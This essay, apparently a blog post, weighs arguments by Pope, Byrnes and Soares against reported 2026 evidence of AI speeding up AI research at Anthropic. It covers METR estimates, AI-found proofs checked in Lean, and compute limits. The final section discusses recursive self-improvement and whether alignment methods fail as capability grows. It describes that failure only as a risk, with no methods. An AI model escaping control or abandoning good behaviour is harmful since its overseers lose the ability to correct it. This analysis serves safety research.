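Both Pope and Christiano expected AI to speed up its own development. METR tried to measure this by placing staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of METR's case.

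According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

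The evidence for a bend also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up, at the model called Mythos, with the same rate of progress on either side. Internal models make that reading hard to sustain. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AIs keep building better AIs.)

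METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, which is 38% of current progress. Pope placed the sharp bend at the point where AI's contribution overtakes people's, and on this simple count it has not yet done so. But METR would not be surprised by a true speedup nearer 1.3 or 3, which would put AI's share at 18% or 53%, so AI may be well short of that point or already past it.

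Whether AI research keeps accelerating as AI does more of it depends on two quantities. Suppose each doubling in the quality of AI multiplies the speed of research by s, and each doubling needs d times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes d/s times as long as the one before. If the first takes twelve months, s is 1.5 and d is 1.2, the next two take 9.6 and 7.7 months, and progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it. If d is 1.8 instead, they take 14.4 and 17.3 months, and progress slows even though AI is doing more and more of the work. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. The material that Anthropic removed includes the analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

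Computing power for experiments is one likely limit, since Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource". An AI that chose its experiments well would need less of it. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to models and 24 human experts. The models planned experiments, which a fixed coding agent ran, and drew conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

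That result bears on an argument between Byrnes and Pope. Pope expected an AI's progress to depend on how much new data it gathered. Byrnes answered that some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, because they have a better sense of which ideas are worth testing. TasteVal measures something close to this sense and finds that AI has it, at least for AI research. Eight tasks with measurable outcomes can't show that AI also has it in biology or economics.

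AI research done by AI also differs from the process behind the human leap. In a reply to the same reader, Byrnes points out that people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with essentially the same brains. AIs designing better AIs would correspond to early humans breeding cleverer children, which never happened. By analogy with human history, Byrnes expects a finished AI to go on learning by itself. The speedup at Anthropic is therefore good evidence that AI could improve very quickly, but it does little to confirm the argument from evolution.

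### Mathematics and the proof checker

Byrnes explains learning without new data with the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who will come out knowing more mathematics. AI can learn mathematics in a similar way, by generating proofs and passing them to Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. But no such checker exists for moral philosophy, military strategy or running a business, where an AI would need the discernment that human mathematicians relied on.

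Selection matters so much because errors compound when ideas build on one another. Suppose a fifth of an AI's new ideas are right, and it accepts 90% of the right ones.

| Wrong ideas accepted | Accepted ideas that are right | Chance that ten in a row are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 96% | 65% |
| None (proof checker) | 100% | 100% |

An AI with the judgement in the first row could have many good ideas and still be unable to build a reliable theory from ten ideas that depend on one another. If developers trained it on the ideas it had accepted, the training might entrench its mistakes. A proof checker removes this problem for anything that a person or an AI can state formally.

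In January 2025 Byrnes observed that no AI had yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself. In February 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* described how one OpenAI model conjectured a formula in particle physics and another proved it. A month later, the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Claude had solved an open problem he had spent several weeks on (quoted in Willison 2026).

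Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. As Scientific American explains, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the function equals zero only where the real part of its input is one half (apart from well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers). The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

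Lean can check that a step is valid, but it doesn't determine which step to try. If a proof needs a hundred steps and there are ten valid moves at each, a blind search has 10¹⁰⁰ possible routes to explore. To find a route that works, a system needs some ability to judge which intermediate results are promising, which is a form of the judgement that Byrnes thought was missing. The proof is also evidence of accumulation. A model is unlikely to hold 17 million lines in context at once, so later parts presumably relied on earlier results that it had stored and could use without rereading.

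It is less clear how much Claude did by itself. In a post by Mowshowitz on the proof, Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Humans were less involved in another case from the same autumn. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reported a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, and said that an internal model had found the core algorithm with no human input. A mathematician disputes how independently OpenAI arrived at the method behind the Navier–Stokes result, but OpenAI denies taking it from anyone. In all these cases, people had already identified the problem as important.

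AI now has all three of Byrnes's ingredients in mathematics, though people still supply many of the goals and certainty comes from the checker. The evidence is much weaker where there is no checker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new ways of evaluating AI in METR's November tests, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

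We should expect this pattern if the broad jump that Byrnes predicts has not happened but parts of it are arriving one field at a time. The pattern also supports Pope's view that models improve in the areas where they are trained, since developers have trained them most heavily on coding and mathematics. A sudden improvement in models' philosophical judgement, without much training in philosophy, would strongly support Byrnes and Soares.

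### Which of Pope's premises still hold

Pope wrote in 2023 that developers use most of their computation on one large training run, while evolution worked through countless short-lived learners. Developers now also train models on many of their own attempts at problems, and a model may reason at length in each attempt. One reader asked whether this long reasoning restores the analogy with evolution. Another replied that training can adjust a model according to what it wrote while reasoning, whereas an animal's experiences were never recorded in its genes. Each attempt also starts from a trained model rather than a newborn. Pope's distinction therefore still holds fairly well.

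The claim that there was no hidden stock to release needs further qualification. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, attributes the recent tenfold yearly growth to reinforcement learning (training by reward), which began as a small part of the total cost. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a budget, developers can do fifty times as much of it and raise total spending by only about half. They can't repeat this once it takes half the budget. The essay therefore predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but the rate that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is still about tenfold a year. So there was some stock to release, though a factor of fifty or a hundred is far smaller than the billionfold waste that Pope found in evolution.

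Pope also argued that reusing the computation used for older models would gain little, because each new model uses so much more. If every model uses ten times as much as the last, all of a model's predecessors together used only 11% as much as it does. But Kaplan writes that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If leading models stop growing at such a pace, passing on what earlier models learned would help more than Pope supposed, because their combined computation would be larger relative to the new model's. Five earlier models of the same size as the new one, for example, would together have used five times as much.

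When a conversation ends, AI models lose most of what they worked out during it. This may be the closest parallel to animals losing what they have learned when they die. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes a disagreement in the field over whether this is a serious bottleneck. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called models' inability to keep learning a "huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was evidence that the problem is easier than it looks.

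If somebody suddenly found a much better way for AIs to pass on what they learn, the result might resemble Pope's explanation of the human leap more than Pope expected. But developers can already save an agent's notes, let other agents read them, and train the next model on the best work of the last. A team of 10,000 agents that shares its findings already has a simple form of culture. A better method would therefore increase an existing flow of knowledge rather than start one from nothing, as Pope thinks human culture did.

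### Whether good behaviour fails at the same time

Neither fast growth in capability nor a change in its rate is evidence for the other half of Soares's forecast, that good behaviour will fail. METR examined both capability growth and behaviour at Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, and finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

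Pope expected ordinary methods for shaping behaviour to keep working after most technical advances, with some adjustments. If developers change a network's design, for example, training from human feedback may need new settings, but it should still work. Pope proposed testing this by picking one method for improving behaviour and one for improving capability, then measuring whether the second weakens the first. Such tests could reveal a gradual loss of control that wouldn't show up on a graph of capability.

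Counting incidents alone would not test Soares's forecast, which concerns the rate and kind of failure and how both change when a model gains new options. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in every million tasks. If people give it ten million tasks in one year and a billion in the next, incidents rise from ten to a thousand, although the model has not changed.

Byrnes would add that today's models can't settle the question, because the most important transition has not happened yet. That is a fair point if its supporters say in advance what the transition would look like, and Byrnes's description is clear enough to test. An AI would have to develop a subject such as economics or philosophy for months, with no proof checker and no person correcting it, and produce ideas that experts recognise as better than their own.
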